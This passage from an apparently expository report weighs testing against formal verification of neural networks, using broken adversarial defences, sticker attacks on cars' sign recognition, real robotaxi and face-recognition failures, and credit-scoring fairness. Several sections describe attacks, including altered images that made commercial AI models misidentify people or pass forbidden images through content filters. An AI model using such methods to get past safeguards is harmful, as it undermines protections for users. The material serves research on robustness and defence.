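Accuracy under attack is only an upper limit on a network's true robustness, because someone may find a better attack. Developers of defences have learned this repeatedly, and their experience is the main experimental evidence that a counterexample may exist even when a search fails to find one.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from papers accepted that year at a leading machine-learning conference. The papers claimed high robustness even against an attacker with full access to the network. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the defences completely and a seventh in part. Their attacks reduced the accuracy of four defences to zero.

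All seven defences disrupted the slope of the network's error, which most attacks follow step by step towards a wrong answer. Making the slope missing, random or misleading stalled these attacks, but the wrong answers were still there, and attacks that used an approximate slope found them. Athalye and colleagues point out that one working attack is enough to break a defence, so a defender has to show that none exists. Their study left out two defences from the same conference that came with proofs.

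In 2017 almost no developers had tested their defences with attacks designed specifically for them, but a third had by 2018 and nearly all had by 2020. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, then picked thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences, almost all of them tested in this way, and broke all thirteen. Most added no robustness at all. The successful attacks used only known techniques and were simpler than those in the original papers, so the developers already had the tools to find them. All but one group of developers replied when sent the results, and every group that replied accepted that the attacks worked.

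Tramèr and colleagues chose these thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, not at random, but they chose them before knowing the results. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) also reports that, by March 2025, later analysis had shown more than thirty published, peer-reviewed defences to be ineffective.

Each of these attacks took expert work, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody could automate it. Carlini and colleagues tested whether language models could. They gave models the paper and working code for each of 51 real defences, and the best model succeeded 21 per cent of the time. Another model reached 75 per cent on 24 simplified versions written for teaching. Language models have become much better at programming since early 2025, so strong attacks are probably easier to build now, both for attackers and for developers who want to test their own work.

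*RobustBench*, the paper that presents the leaderboard of the same name, reports that the leaderboard's standard attacks find more errors than almost all of the original evaluations did. This makes it harder to publish an inflated result. Four published defences on the CIFAR-10 list have an accuracy below 2 per cent under attack. But a standard set of attacks can also miss errors. One network from 2021 has an accuracy of 71.28 per cent under AutoAttack, and a further attack lowers it to 64.20 per cent.

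Some results have held up. Two of the nine defences from 2018 did not rely on a hidden slope, and one of them was a thorough form of training on altered images. Athalye and colleagues measured its accuracy under attack at 47 per cent, and RobustBench lists a network trained this way at 44.04 per cent. The leaderboard also includes a small network with a proved accuracy of 32.24 per cent. Attacks reduce its accuracy to 32.64 per cent, so they found nearly all the images on which it can be made to fail. Testing can therefore be very accurate, but in this case the proof was needed to confirm it.

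### Counterexamples planted on purpose

In most of these experiments, nobody knew how many counterexamples existed. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *SoundnessBench* by planting them. They trained 26 small networks, each with at most 75 input values, on random data. For each network, they picked ten inputs and planted a counterexample within ε = 0.2 or 0.5 of each one, on a scale from −1 to 1. They trained the network to answer wrongly at the planted points and correctly at any other nearby point that an attack reached.

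They then searched around each input with AutoAttack and with a second method that took 5,000 steps from each of 1,000 starting points. The searches missed the counterexamples for 206 of the 260 inputs (79 per cent), after up to five million steps on each.

That share does not apply to ordinary networks, whose developers are not trying to hide anything. The planted points were also hard to hit. In two networks that the team measured, they lay on average only 0.00026 and 0.00073 from the boundary where the network's answers become correct. The experiment shows that a long and competent search can fail even when a counterexample exists.

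The same networks can expose faulty verifiers, because any proof of robustness around a planted counterexample must be false. Zhou and colleagues found errors in three verifiers this way. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each reported up to 10 of the 206 false properties as proved, and the 2023 version of Marabou reported 29. The first two used the same software library, which computed wrong bounds for one type of layer. Its developers have since corrected it. The 2024 version of Marabou and a fourth verifier, PyRAT, produced no false proofs on the networks they could process.

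A verifier can therefore be sound in theory and still give wrong answers in practice. On the simplest image networks in the collection, no verifier proved more than 47.5 per cent of the ordinary cases, those without a planted counterexample, within 100 seconds. Verifiers still have an advantage over attacks when neither can settle a case, because a verifier that runs out of time returns no verdict, while an attack that finds nothing raises the network's score.

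### Stickers on real road signs

An attacker in a digital experiment can set every pixel exactly, but an attacker on the road can change only the object, which the camera records from many distances and in changing light. In 2016 Sharif and colleagues fooled face recognition with printed spectacle frames, and in 2018 Eykholt and colleagues used stickers to make sign classifiers misread stop signs. These trials showed that attacks can work in the physical world, but did not measure how well they would work on products that people buy.

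*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested such attacks on four commercial cars. Only two earlier studies had done so, each on a single model. The team borrowed or rented 2023 and 2024 models from leading brands in the United States. The paper does not match results to cars, but lists five candidates: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. Two of the four cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise a 25 mph speed limit, which made five functions to attack.

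Wang and colleagues used three published methods, from 2018, 2019 and 2022, that alter a sign so that a recognition system no longer detects it. None of the original teams had released its code, so they rebuilt the methods and checked them against the published results. Without access to the software in the cars, they designed each attack on one of two publicly available networks. The three methods, two networks and five functions made 30 combinations. They drove each car towards the altered sign three times for every combination, at 5 mph, on the roof of a car park in afternoon sun. An attack counted as a success if the car's display failed to show the sign when it should have.

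| Car | Sign | Attacks that hid the sign | Car remembers signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stop | 0 of 6 | No |
| 2 | Stop | 2 of 6 | Yes |
| 2 | 25 mph | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| 3 | 25 mph | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| 4 | 25 mph | 0 of 6 | Yes |

All the cars recognised the unaltered signs every time. Two attacks hid the stop sign from car 2 in all three runs, and the other 28 combinations never worked. The overall success rate was 6.67 per cent. In the original papers, the same methods had succeeded an average of 51.6 per cent of the time against research networks that the attackers had not designed them for.

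The published success rates did not predict which attacks would work on the cars. The 2022 method had the highest published rate, 89.8 per cent against unfamiliar networks, but failed on every car. One of the two successes came from the 2018 method, whose published rate was 18.9 per cent. Car 2's stop-sign function, a commercial product, was easier to fool than the research networks.

### The effect of remembering signs

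Wang and colleagues suspected that the explanation lay partly in how the cars handle a sign after detecting it. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Cars 2, 3 and 4 behaved as though the sign were still there. These cars store the sign and its position until they have passed it, however long that takes.

An attack that hides a sign must then succeed all the way along the approach, because one brief detection is enough for the car to store it. An attack that makes a car see a sign that isn't there has to succeed only once. Suppose that the approach consists of m stretches of road, each long enough for the car to store a sign, and that an attack works on each stretch with probability x, independently of the others. The chances of success are then

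hiding a real sign: xᵐ

making a false sign appear: 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ

With x = 0.5 and m = 5, an attack has a 3.1 per cent chance of hiding a sign and a 96.9 per cent chance of producing a false one. A researcher who averaged over all the camera images would report 50 per cent for both.

The team applied a version of this calculation to outdoor measurements on research networks. Against a network the attacker knew completely, the 2018 method hid the stop sign in 56.8 per cent of images on average. It always worked at 25 to 30 metres but only 10.0 per cent of the time at 5 to 10 metres. The estimated chance of hiding the sign from a car with a memory was 6.6 per cent. False signs were much more effective. Against six networks unfamiliar to the attacker, the 2019 method had an estimated 64.2 per cent chance of success with a false sign and 12.4 per cent with hiding a real one.

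Memory cannot fully explain the results for the individual cars. All six attacks on car 1 failed, although it has no such memory. The attacks defeated only one function, stop-sign recognition in car 2, which has the memory that should have protected it. Differences between the cars' recognition networks probably matter at least as much, but nobody outside the companies can inspect those networks.

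The low success rate is also weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Three failures in a row are compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a success rate as high as 63 per cent. Wang and colleagues tried only to hide signs from the cars, which by their own analysis is the harder task. They estimate that their findings cover at least 33.2 per cent of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023, but that figure counts every car sold by five brands, and they tested only one model from each of four brands. However, the tests checked only what the cars displayed, so they do not show that car 2 would have driven through a junction or that its driver would have missed the sign.

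### Would an attacker bother with small changes?

In 2018 Gilmer and colleagues objected to the whole line of research, arguing that real attackers are not limited to tiny changes. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can simply put a bin bag over it, which would hide it from any camera. The road tests give this objection some support, since carefully designed stickers failed in 28 of 30 combinations.

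Those stickers also fall outside the property that verifiers usually prove. A proof might show that a network reads a stop sign correctly whenever each pixel changes by at most 8 levels, about 3 per cent of the brightness range. A sticker changes part of the image by much more than that, so such a proof does not cover the two attacks that worked on car 2. Nor does it cover turning or shifting the sign in the picture, which Cullen and colleagues say the usual guarantees are unlikely to include.

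Defenders of this research can reply that robustness to small changes is a minimum requirement. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that because digital images often store brightness in 256 levels and discard any finer difference, a classifier has no good reason to change its answer over a difference smaller than one level. A network that does so has a fault, whether or not anyone exploits it. The requirement can also be stated exactly, whereas nobody has an equally exact definition of every way to obscure a sign. Any laboratory can test a network under the rule "no pixel changes by more than 8 levels", and RobustBench uses this rule to track progress, from 44.04 per cent for a defence published in 2018 to 73.71 per cent in 2024.

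The argument is strongest for the smallest changes. A limit of 8 levels allows changes well beyond rounding, although people can usually still recognise the object. Meeting the requirement may also make a network less accurate on ordinary images, and a carmaker that installs it would then accept the extra errors on every journey, even without an attacker. Passing the minimum gives little evidence of robustness to larger changes, so a network that meets it may still miss a partly covered sign. The argument justifies measuring robustness to small changes, but not treating the result as a measure of safety on the road.

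The objection is much weaker where a person looks at the same image as the network. A guard would stop someone who wore a mask, but probably not someone in patterned glasses. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) accept that stickers and other crude methods often achieve the same ends as invisible changes, but they describe a setting in which the attacker needs the change to be invisible. Many people now ask AI assistants whether a picture is genuine or who appears in it, and they assume the assistant sees what they see.

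Zhang and colleagues altered images to fool publicly available networks, then gave the images to six commercial models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.2. They made hundreds of attempts to make a model mistake one person for another or to get forbidden images past a content filter. The techniques were about a decade old, and their success rates ranged from 22 to 100 per cent. The team regards these rates as a lower limit, because a real attacker could try several versions in private and use the best.

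These attacks carried over to unfamiliar systems far better than the stickers did to cars, probably in part because the models received the altered file directly, with no camera, distance or weather in between. The experiment is only indirect evidence about face recognition at a border or a door, since it used general-purpose assistants and pictures of well-known people. It does show, however, why an attacker would not use a cruder method, such as replacing the photograph with one of somebody else. That would fool the assistant just as well, but the user would see the wrong face.

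## Failures recorded in deployed driving and face recognition systems

The best-documented failures of self-driving cars and face recognition happened in ordinary use, without an attacker. To rule them out beforehand, engineers would usually have had to state and prove a property other than local robustness.

### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Volvo that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across the road. The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reported in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software labelled her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, and later as a bicycle, switching back and forth several times, but never as a pedestrian.

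The software used an object's earlier positions to predict where it was going, but discarded them whenever the object's label changed, so it kept losing the evidence that the pedestrian was crossing the road. Uber had also not designed the software to account for people who cross away from a marked crossing. The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact, but Uber had built in a one-second delay to avoid braking hard for false alarms. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the safety operator's failure to watch the road while she looked at her phone, and also faulted Uber's risk management.

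A proof of local robustness would have covered each sensor reading separately. As Herzberg walked and the car approached, the readings changed by far more than any usual ε, so the label could have switched even in a network proved locally robust. A more useful property would be that the car brakes for any object on a collision course, whatever its label. This property involves several seconds of driving and several parts of the software. An engineer who wrote it down would have seen without a verifier that the one-second delay conflicts with it.

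### Waymo and school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm. In autumn 2025 a video from Atlanta showed a driverless car from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, going around such a bus while children were getting off. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation on 17 October with the notice *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (NHTSA, 2025).

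Waymo explained the fault in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars had long included a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on. Waymo dates the first known case to 22 September. Its engineers noticed the rising number of cases in October, and the company installed a correction on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

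By this account, the fault lay in prediction and planning. The cars had already stopped or begun to stop for the bus, so a correct proof that the image network recognises school buses under small pixel changes could still have missed the fault. Waymo needed to verify that a car stays stopped while the bus's lights flash or its arm is out. If the planning software receives the bus, its lights and its arm as separate variables, an engineer can state this property without mentioning pixels.

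However, such a proof would apply to only one version of the software. The feature for priority vehicles caused no trouble of this kind until Waymo changed another component, so the company would have had to repeat the proof for the August release. Rerunning a set of simulated bus stops before every release might have caught the same fault with less work.

The Austin school district told NHTSA of five more illegal school bus passes by Waymo cars in November after the software updates, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Some of these cars may not yet have had the correction. By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations in all, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

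NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a detailed account of one case that clearly came after the fix. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car without passengers was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus in Austin. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car did.

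In this case a human assistant gave the wrong answer, and a proof about a neural network cannot rule out human error. A specification for the whole system could require the car to wait regardless of the assistant's answer. But the car would then stay stopped whenever its software mistook a parked bus for an active one, which is presumably one reason Waymo employs assistants.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006, which covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles, to find out whether the software fix was adequate and what caused the later school bus incidents. NHTSA wrote that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post about the filing, notes that NHTSA keeps the total confidential. Waymo responded that it had made "significant improvements"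 and had received no citations since March.

Both statements can be true. The fault existed for about eight weeks before the fix, and roughly 35 school weeks passed between the fix and the query. If the count covers both periods, most incidents would fall after the fix even if the weekly number had dropped by three quarters. The regulator's statement therefore shows that the fix did not end the incidents, but not that the cars pass buses as often as before. A lack of citations is also weaker evidence than a lack of incidents, because someone has to record a violation and issue the ticket.

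### Closed lanes, floods and police signals

On 11 and 19 April 2026, six Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. The company restricted freeway driving until it had made changes. On 18 May, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles, Waymo attributes such events to giving other freeway hazards too much priority "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". The first is a planning fault and the second a perception fault, but the report does not break down the events by cause.

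All the cars had new software by 29 June. Waymo recorded eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). California then barred the company's driverless cars from its freeways, and Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide. In November it issued a new recall covering 4,488 vehicles (Rivers, 2026). Waymo was still working on a remedy when it announced the recall (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026). The company reported no collisions or injuries from these events. It has described the circumstances as unusual but has not said publicly why the June correction was not enough.

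The seven cars that entered closed lanes on one day are an example of how a fleet's errors are not independent. Robotaxis with the same software are likely to repeat an error wherever the same conditions occur, whereas human drivers have different habits and make different mistakes. Treating each robotaxi trip as an independent trial therefore overestimates how much evidence of safety a record without errors provides.

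After the June recall, the safety engineer Philip Koopman wrote in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* that he doubted the company's process for checking quick corrections was credible. He also asked whether a switch to end-to-end machine learning, in which networks learn to turn sensor data into driving with few hand-written steps, had made corrections harder. The public filings do not settle this question. If it has, verification becomes harder too, because such a system may have no variable for "closed lane" that a specification could refer to.

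Two other recalls concern what a car does after it has detected something. In May 2026 Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles, telling NHTSA that a car might detect a flooded lane and slow down without stopping. The second recall of November followed a collision at a junction where an officer was directing traffic. The car had followed the officer's directions, but then something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November. A suitable property would require that once an officer has stopped a car, it waits for a new signal even while the officer is out of sight, so the software must store the officer's instruction.

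| Failure | Published cause | Property that would have excluded it |
|---|---|---|
| Tempe, 2018 | Perception, prediction and a built-in braking delay | Brake for anything on a collision course, whatever its label |
| School buses, autumn 2025 | Prediction and planning | Stay stopped while the bus signals |
| School bus, 12 January 2026 | Remote assistant's wrong answer; still under investigation | Stay stopped, whatever the assistant answers |
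| Construction zones, spring 2026 | Perception, planning or both | Never enter a lane that signs or cones close |
| Closed lanes, autumn 2026 | Not public | The same |
| Flooded roads, 2026 | Planning | Stop before a flooded lane |
| Police signals, 2026 | Officer out of view; details not public | Wait for the officer's next signal |

Even these properties need exceptions. For instance, a car that is already in a closed lane should leave it, and a car should enter one if a police officer directs it there. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions*, argues that driving is social behaviour as well as a matter of rules. His example is a Waymo car that tried to pass a rolling roadblock, in which a police car weaves across all lanes to hold back traffic. He lists further cases, such as someone other than a police officer waving cars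 through a red light, and expects companies to solve them as they arise. A verifier can prove only what someone has thought to specify, so it would miss any case left out.

### Tesla's cameras in poor visibility

The failure closest to robustness research involves Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras and requires a driver to watch the road. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2024 after four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. In March 2026 the regulator upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, a more advanced stage, and widened it to about 3.2 million vehicles. It found that, in the crashes it had reviewed, the system failed to detect poor camera visibility or warned the driver only just before impact. It also found that the system lost track of vehicles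 ahead or never detected them.

This perception fault starts when fog or glare changes the camera image. They alter many pixels by large amounts in a pattern, while the usual proof covers small, unrelated changes to each pixel. A useful specification would require the system to warn the driver and slow down whenever the cameras could no longer detect a vehicle within stopping distance. To prove that the system meets this requirement, engineers would need a mathematical description of how fog and glare affect the cameras. NHTSA has described how the system behaved, but nobody has published which part of Tesla's network failed or why.

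### Robotaxis compared with human drivers

Robotaxi crash statistics are the strongest reason for judging these systems by their record. Waymo's researchers published the most detailed comparison, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano and colleagues, 2025). They compared the crashes that Waymo must report to NHTSA with police-recorded crashes of human drivers in the same cities and on similar roads. The researchers adjusted the human injury figures upwards because people do not report every crash to the police.

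Over 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025, Waymo's cars had 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than the human benchmark, and 82 per cent fewer that injured cyclists. Crashes with a suspected serious injury or death were 85 per cent rarer, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 39 to 99 per cent. The interval is wide because there were so few such crashes. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports later Waymo figures, based on more driving, of 80 per cent fewer injury crashes and 91 per cent fewer serious ones. Rivers notes that in September 2026 the company put the reduction in serious crashes at 95 per cent.

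A 2024 study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re also found fewer insurance claims than expected for human drivers. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had nine claims for property damage and two for bodily injury, compared with 78 and 26 expected at the human rate. One advantage of using claims is that people with a financial interest file them, although Waymo took part in the study.

The 56.7-million-mile study covers ordinary streets, so it doesn't cover the freeway faults. The human benchmark includes drunk and tired drivers and old cars, so a robotaxi could beat it and still do worse than a sober, attentive driver in a new car. There have also been too few deaths for a precise comparison, for the reason Kalra and Paddock worked out for test-driving. Still, errors in the benchmark would have to be very large to remove an 80 per cent difference. Nobody has proved a property of a driving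 network that would imply a comparable reduction in injuries. A regulator would have good reason to prefer a fleet with this record to one with only proofs of robustness to small pixel changes.

In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during drop-off hours, and the child had minor injuries. Waymo stated that the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph and that, according to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. That comparison is not enough to assess the car's driving, because it doesn't address whether the car should already have been driving more cautiously near a school and young pedestrians, which NHTSA is investigating.

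Crash statistics can also miss a fault completely. Waymo's school bus filing lists 12 citations and no collisions in the seven weeks to 14 November 2025, so a company that looked only at crashes would have had no reason to correct the software until a car hit a child. The fleet drove about two million miles a week that autumn, according to NHTSA, which works out to one citation for every 1.2 million miles. Reported injuries in human driving are about as rare, at one for every 1.3 million miles.

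### Unequal error rates in face recognition

Face recognition software converts each photograph into a list of numbers and calculates how similar two lists are. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, the software reports a match. A false positive is a match between two different people, and a false negative is a failure to match two photographs of the same person. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but produces more false negatives.

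The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) measured false positives and false negatives by demographic group in *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019). It tested 189 algorithms on about 18 million photographs of 8 million people. When the software compared two photographs, false positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. In photographs from immigration applications and border crossings, the rates were highest for West African, East African and East Asian people and lowest for Eastern Europeans. In American police photographs, they were highest for American Indians. Women usually had more false positives than men. False negative rates differed much less, often by less than a factor of three.

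The differences between groups varied by product, so results for one product are weak evidence about another. Several algorithms from Chinese developers had low false positive rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that the choice of training photographs matters. Some algorithms for searching a database showed no detectable difference in false positives between groups.

NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 8* (Grother, 2022) examines how to summarise differences in error rates between demographic groups in one number, and NIST continues to publish results online for new algorithms. One summary divides the highest group's false positive rate by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates. Suppose three groups have one false positive per 100,000 comparisons and a fourth group has 100. The geometric mean is the fourth root of 100, or about 3.2, so the ratio is about 32. With the ordinary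 average, 25.75, the ratio would be 3.9, because the fourth group raises the ordinary average much more than the geometric mean. A purchaser who sets a maximum ratio therefore has to specify which average to use.

A British test shows the size of the differences in software that police were using. The National Physical Laboratory tested the algorithm that searches custody photographs in the Police National Database, and the government published the findings in December 2025. The laboratory measured how often a search for someone who is not in the database still returns a match. At one threshold setting, the rates were as follows.

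| Person searched for | False positive rate | False matches in 10,000 such searches |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 4 |
| Asian | 4.0% | 400 |
| Black | 5.5% | 550 |
| Black men | 0.4% | 40 |
| Black women | 9.9% | 990 |

A higher threshold would have reduced these errors. The *Guardian* reported that police leaders ordered one after learning of the bias, then reversed the decision because the share of searches that produced possible matches had fallen from 56 to 14 per cent. The Home Office said it had bought a new algorithm that showed no statistically significant bias in tests.

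The size of the database matters as well. If each comparison with a stranger has a probability p of a false match, and the comparisons are independent, a search of N photographs produces at least one false match with probability

1 − (1 − p)^N

If a police search compares a face with a million photographs, and each comparison has a one in ten million chance of a false match, the chance of at least one false match is about 10 per cent. For another group with a false match rate of one in a million, it is 63 per cent. An error rate that looks negligible for unlocking a phone can therefore produce frequent false matches in a police search.

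A local robustness proof does not address these failures, since it can hold for a wrong match as well as a right one. Two strangers' photographs usually differ by far more than ε, so the proof also does not establish whether the software can tell them apart.

The matched-pair check for individual fairness is also hard to apply to face recognition. A loan application may have an entry for sex that a program can change without altering the rest, but a photograph has no such entry for sex or race. The property at issue is group fairness, for instance that no group's false positive rate is more than twice another's. Whether it holds depends on the people in the photographs, the cameras, the threshold and the database, as well as the network. Testers can estimate the error rates from a representative sample and attach a statistical guarantee, which is close to what the American and British laboratories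 have done.

### Wrongful arrests

In January 2020, Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, for stealing watches after face recognition software matched his driving licence photograph to a poor image from a shop's camera. His was the first wrongful arrest of this kind to become public in the United States. In February 2023 the same department arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking she had not committed. By January 2025 the *Washington Post* had identified at least eight Americans whom police had wrongly arrested after a face recognition match.

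Angela Lipps, from Tennessee, spent more than five months in jail in 2025 over bank fraud in North Dakota, until bank records showed that she had been in Tennessee at the time. In January 2026 British police arrested Alvi Choudhury, from Southampton, for a burglary in Milton Keynes, a city he had never visited. The *Guardian* reported that a search of custody photographs had matched him to another man of South Asian heritage.

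Most of the Americans in the known cases are Black, which fits the higher false positive rates for Black people that NIST found in many algorithms. But the cases can't be used to calculate error rates by group, because police do not always disclose that they used face recognition, nobody publishes a full count of searches, and some groups may appear in searches and custody databases more often than others. Lipps is white, so people can be misidentified even if their group has a low error rate.

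In these cases people also confirmed the match. A security contractor who had seen only the shop's recording picked Williams from a set of photographs, and the police force that wanted Choudhury said its officers had compared the images themselves. This is a weak check because the software selects faces that resemble the suspect, so a person comparing them is likely to see the same resemblance. In a 2024 settlement with Williams, Detroit agreed that its officers would no longer arrest anyone based solely on a face recognition match, or on a photo line-up that follows directly from one. This change in police procedure would have prevented most of these arrests.

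### Limits of the field record

These records are stronger evidence of harm than any laboratory experiment. They show that Herzberg died and Lipps went to jail, and crash data also show how often some harms occur. The frequency of many other faults is unknown because outsiders don't know either the number of failures, as with the school buses, or the number of uses, as with police searches.

Causes are harder to establish because Waymo's filings name a function, such as prediction, but omit the network's weights and the inputs that led to the error. Without these, an outside engineer cannot rerun the software on those inputs to check whether a correction removed the fault or only made it rarer. Even Waymo may find this difficult, since it recalled cars over problems with closed lanes in June and again in November.

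A good record also cannot reveal a fault that a later software release introduces. Government Technology reported that Waymo's system passed 100 million miles in July 2025. According to the company, the school bus fault first appeared in the software released the following month.

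## Lending data and enforcement cases

Most American mortgage lenders must report the applications they receive and their decisions, so researchers can calculate how often lenders refuse applicants from each racial and ethnic group. In 2023 lenders reported about ten million applications. According to *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), they refused 16.6 per cent of Black applicants, 12.0 per cent of Hispanic white applicants and 5.8 per cent of non-Hispanic white applicants for conventional home purchase loans, which have no government insurance. These rates do not show whether a neural network made any of the decisions, or whether it treated anyone unfairly.

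### Which models lenders use

Industry surveys usually ask about AI in general. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey run with the Financial Conduct Authority, found that 75 per cent of firms used AI, up from 58 per cent in 2022. Foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad data, made up 17 per cent of the uses. According to Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*, the survey covered 118 firms, and 46 per cent reported only a partial understanding of the AI they used. In the United States, 38 per cent of mortgage lenders used AI in 2024, according to a figure cited by Agarwal and colleagues. None of these figures gives the share of credit decisions that depend on a neural network.

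Lenders can use simpler models than neural networks. Equifax's *How Neural Network Models Put Financial Services Within Reach* calls logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability of default, the old industry standard. A scorecard does much the same with points. In an example from Miller (2020), in *Explainable AI in practice*, an applicant gets 40, 60 or 75 points for one variable, depending on the band they fall into. Other lenders use decision trees, which sort applicants through a series of yes-or-no questions, and often combine many trees into one model.

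Equifax, one of the three large American credit bureaus, sells NeuroDecision, a neural network for credit scoring. Equifax (2018) described it at launch as the first machine-learning credit scoring system to comply with regulation. FICO, which produces the best-known American credit score, has also developed neural networks for lending. But CIO Dive reported around the time of the Equifax launch that FICO was using AI to group similar customers and then build scorecards for them. A lender can check a scorecard by reading its table of points.

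Pham and colleagues are right that companies use neural networks in credit rating, but nobody has shown that most credit decisions depend on them. Much of the evidence on unequal lending concerns simpler models or does not identify the model.

### A guarantee built into the network

NeuroDecision is monotonic, which means that each input can move the score in only one direction. For an input i that should help the applicant, the specification is:

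for every x and x′ that differ only in input i, if x′ᵢ ≥ xᵢ, then s(x′) ≥ s(x).

Here s is the credit score. Equifax's *Summer of AI* gives the example of a borrower who repays on time every month and whose score rises as a result. An unconstrained network can break this rule. Suppose x is the number of years of on-time payments and the score is

s = 2 · ReLU(x) − 3 · ReLU(x − 4)

After four years the score is 8. After six it is 12 − 6 = 6, so two more years of reliable payment have lowered it.

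Equifax prevents this by removing what Miller calls negative paths. A path leads from an input through the neurons to the score, and it is negative if the product of its weights is negative. The example has two paths, with products of 2 and −3, so the slope of the score is 2 − 3 = −1 once both neurons are active. Without the negative path, the score can only rise as the input increases.

The same argument works for larger networks. The slope of the score is a sum over paths through the network. Each path contributes the product of its weights and the slopes of its neurons. If no product of weights is negative and no neuron's output falls when its input rises, the sum cannot be negative. This proves the property for every applicant without a search.

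A lender that builds a property into its network this way does not need a verifier for that property, although someone should still check the weights of the installed version. FICO's *Trusted AI* also argues for design over testing. It criticises training many networks and searching for a monotonic one, because this takes a lot of computation and may not find the best network. FICO instead adds constraints to the training.

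Monotonicity makes a network less flexible. A monotonic network cannot learn that moderate borrowing is safer than either very little or a great deal, unless its developers first recode the input. Monotonicity also does not prevent discrimination. If a lender counts the default rate at an applicant's former college against them, a monotonic network will do so consistently, even if this mainly harms Black applicants.

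### How a model can pass the matched-pair check and still treat groups unequally

American law bars lenders from basing credit decisions on sex or race. A model that does not receive an applicant's sex gives the same answer for two applicants who differ only in sex, so it passes the matched-pair check for sex without any calculation. The check would therefore find nothing in many lenders' models, though it could find violations in the COMPAS network that Athavale and colleagues checked, which had ethnicity as an input.

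A model that never receives race can still depend on it through a proxy, an input correlated with race, such as a postcode, school or spending pattern.

Suppose a lender receives applications from two groups, A and B. In each group, half the applicants earn $55,000 and half earn $65,000. In the north of the city live 80 per cent of group A and 20 per cent of group B. Income does not depend on where people live. The lender's model does not use group membership. It adds $10,000 to the income of anyone from the north and approves every applicant whose adjusted income is at least $65,000.

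Everyone from the north gets a loan, but only the better-paid half from the south does. The approval rates are:

group A: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9

group B: 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6

If changing an applicant's group never changes a lender's decision, a verifier would correctly prove individual fairness. The lender could still approve 90 per cent of one group and 60 per cent of another, even when both groups have the same incomes.

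If the model ignores the postcode, it approves 50 per cent of each group. But if incomes differ, so that 70 per cent of group A and 40 per cent of group B earn $65,000, it approves those percentages of each group, and the gap is again 30 percentage points.

| Model and applicants | Group A approved | Group B approved | Decisions that change with group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses postcode, equal incomes | 90% | 60% | None |
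| Ignores postcode, equal incomes | 50% | 50% | None |
| Ignores postcode, unequal incomes | 70% | 40% | None |

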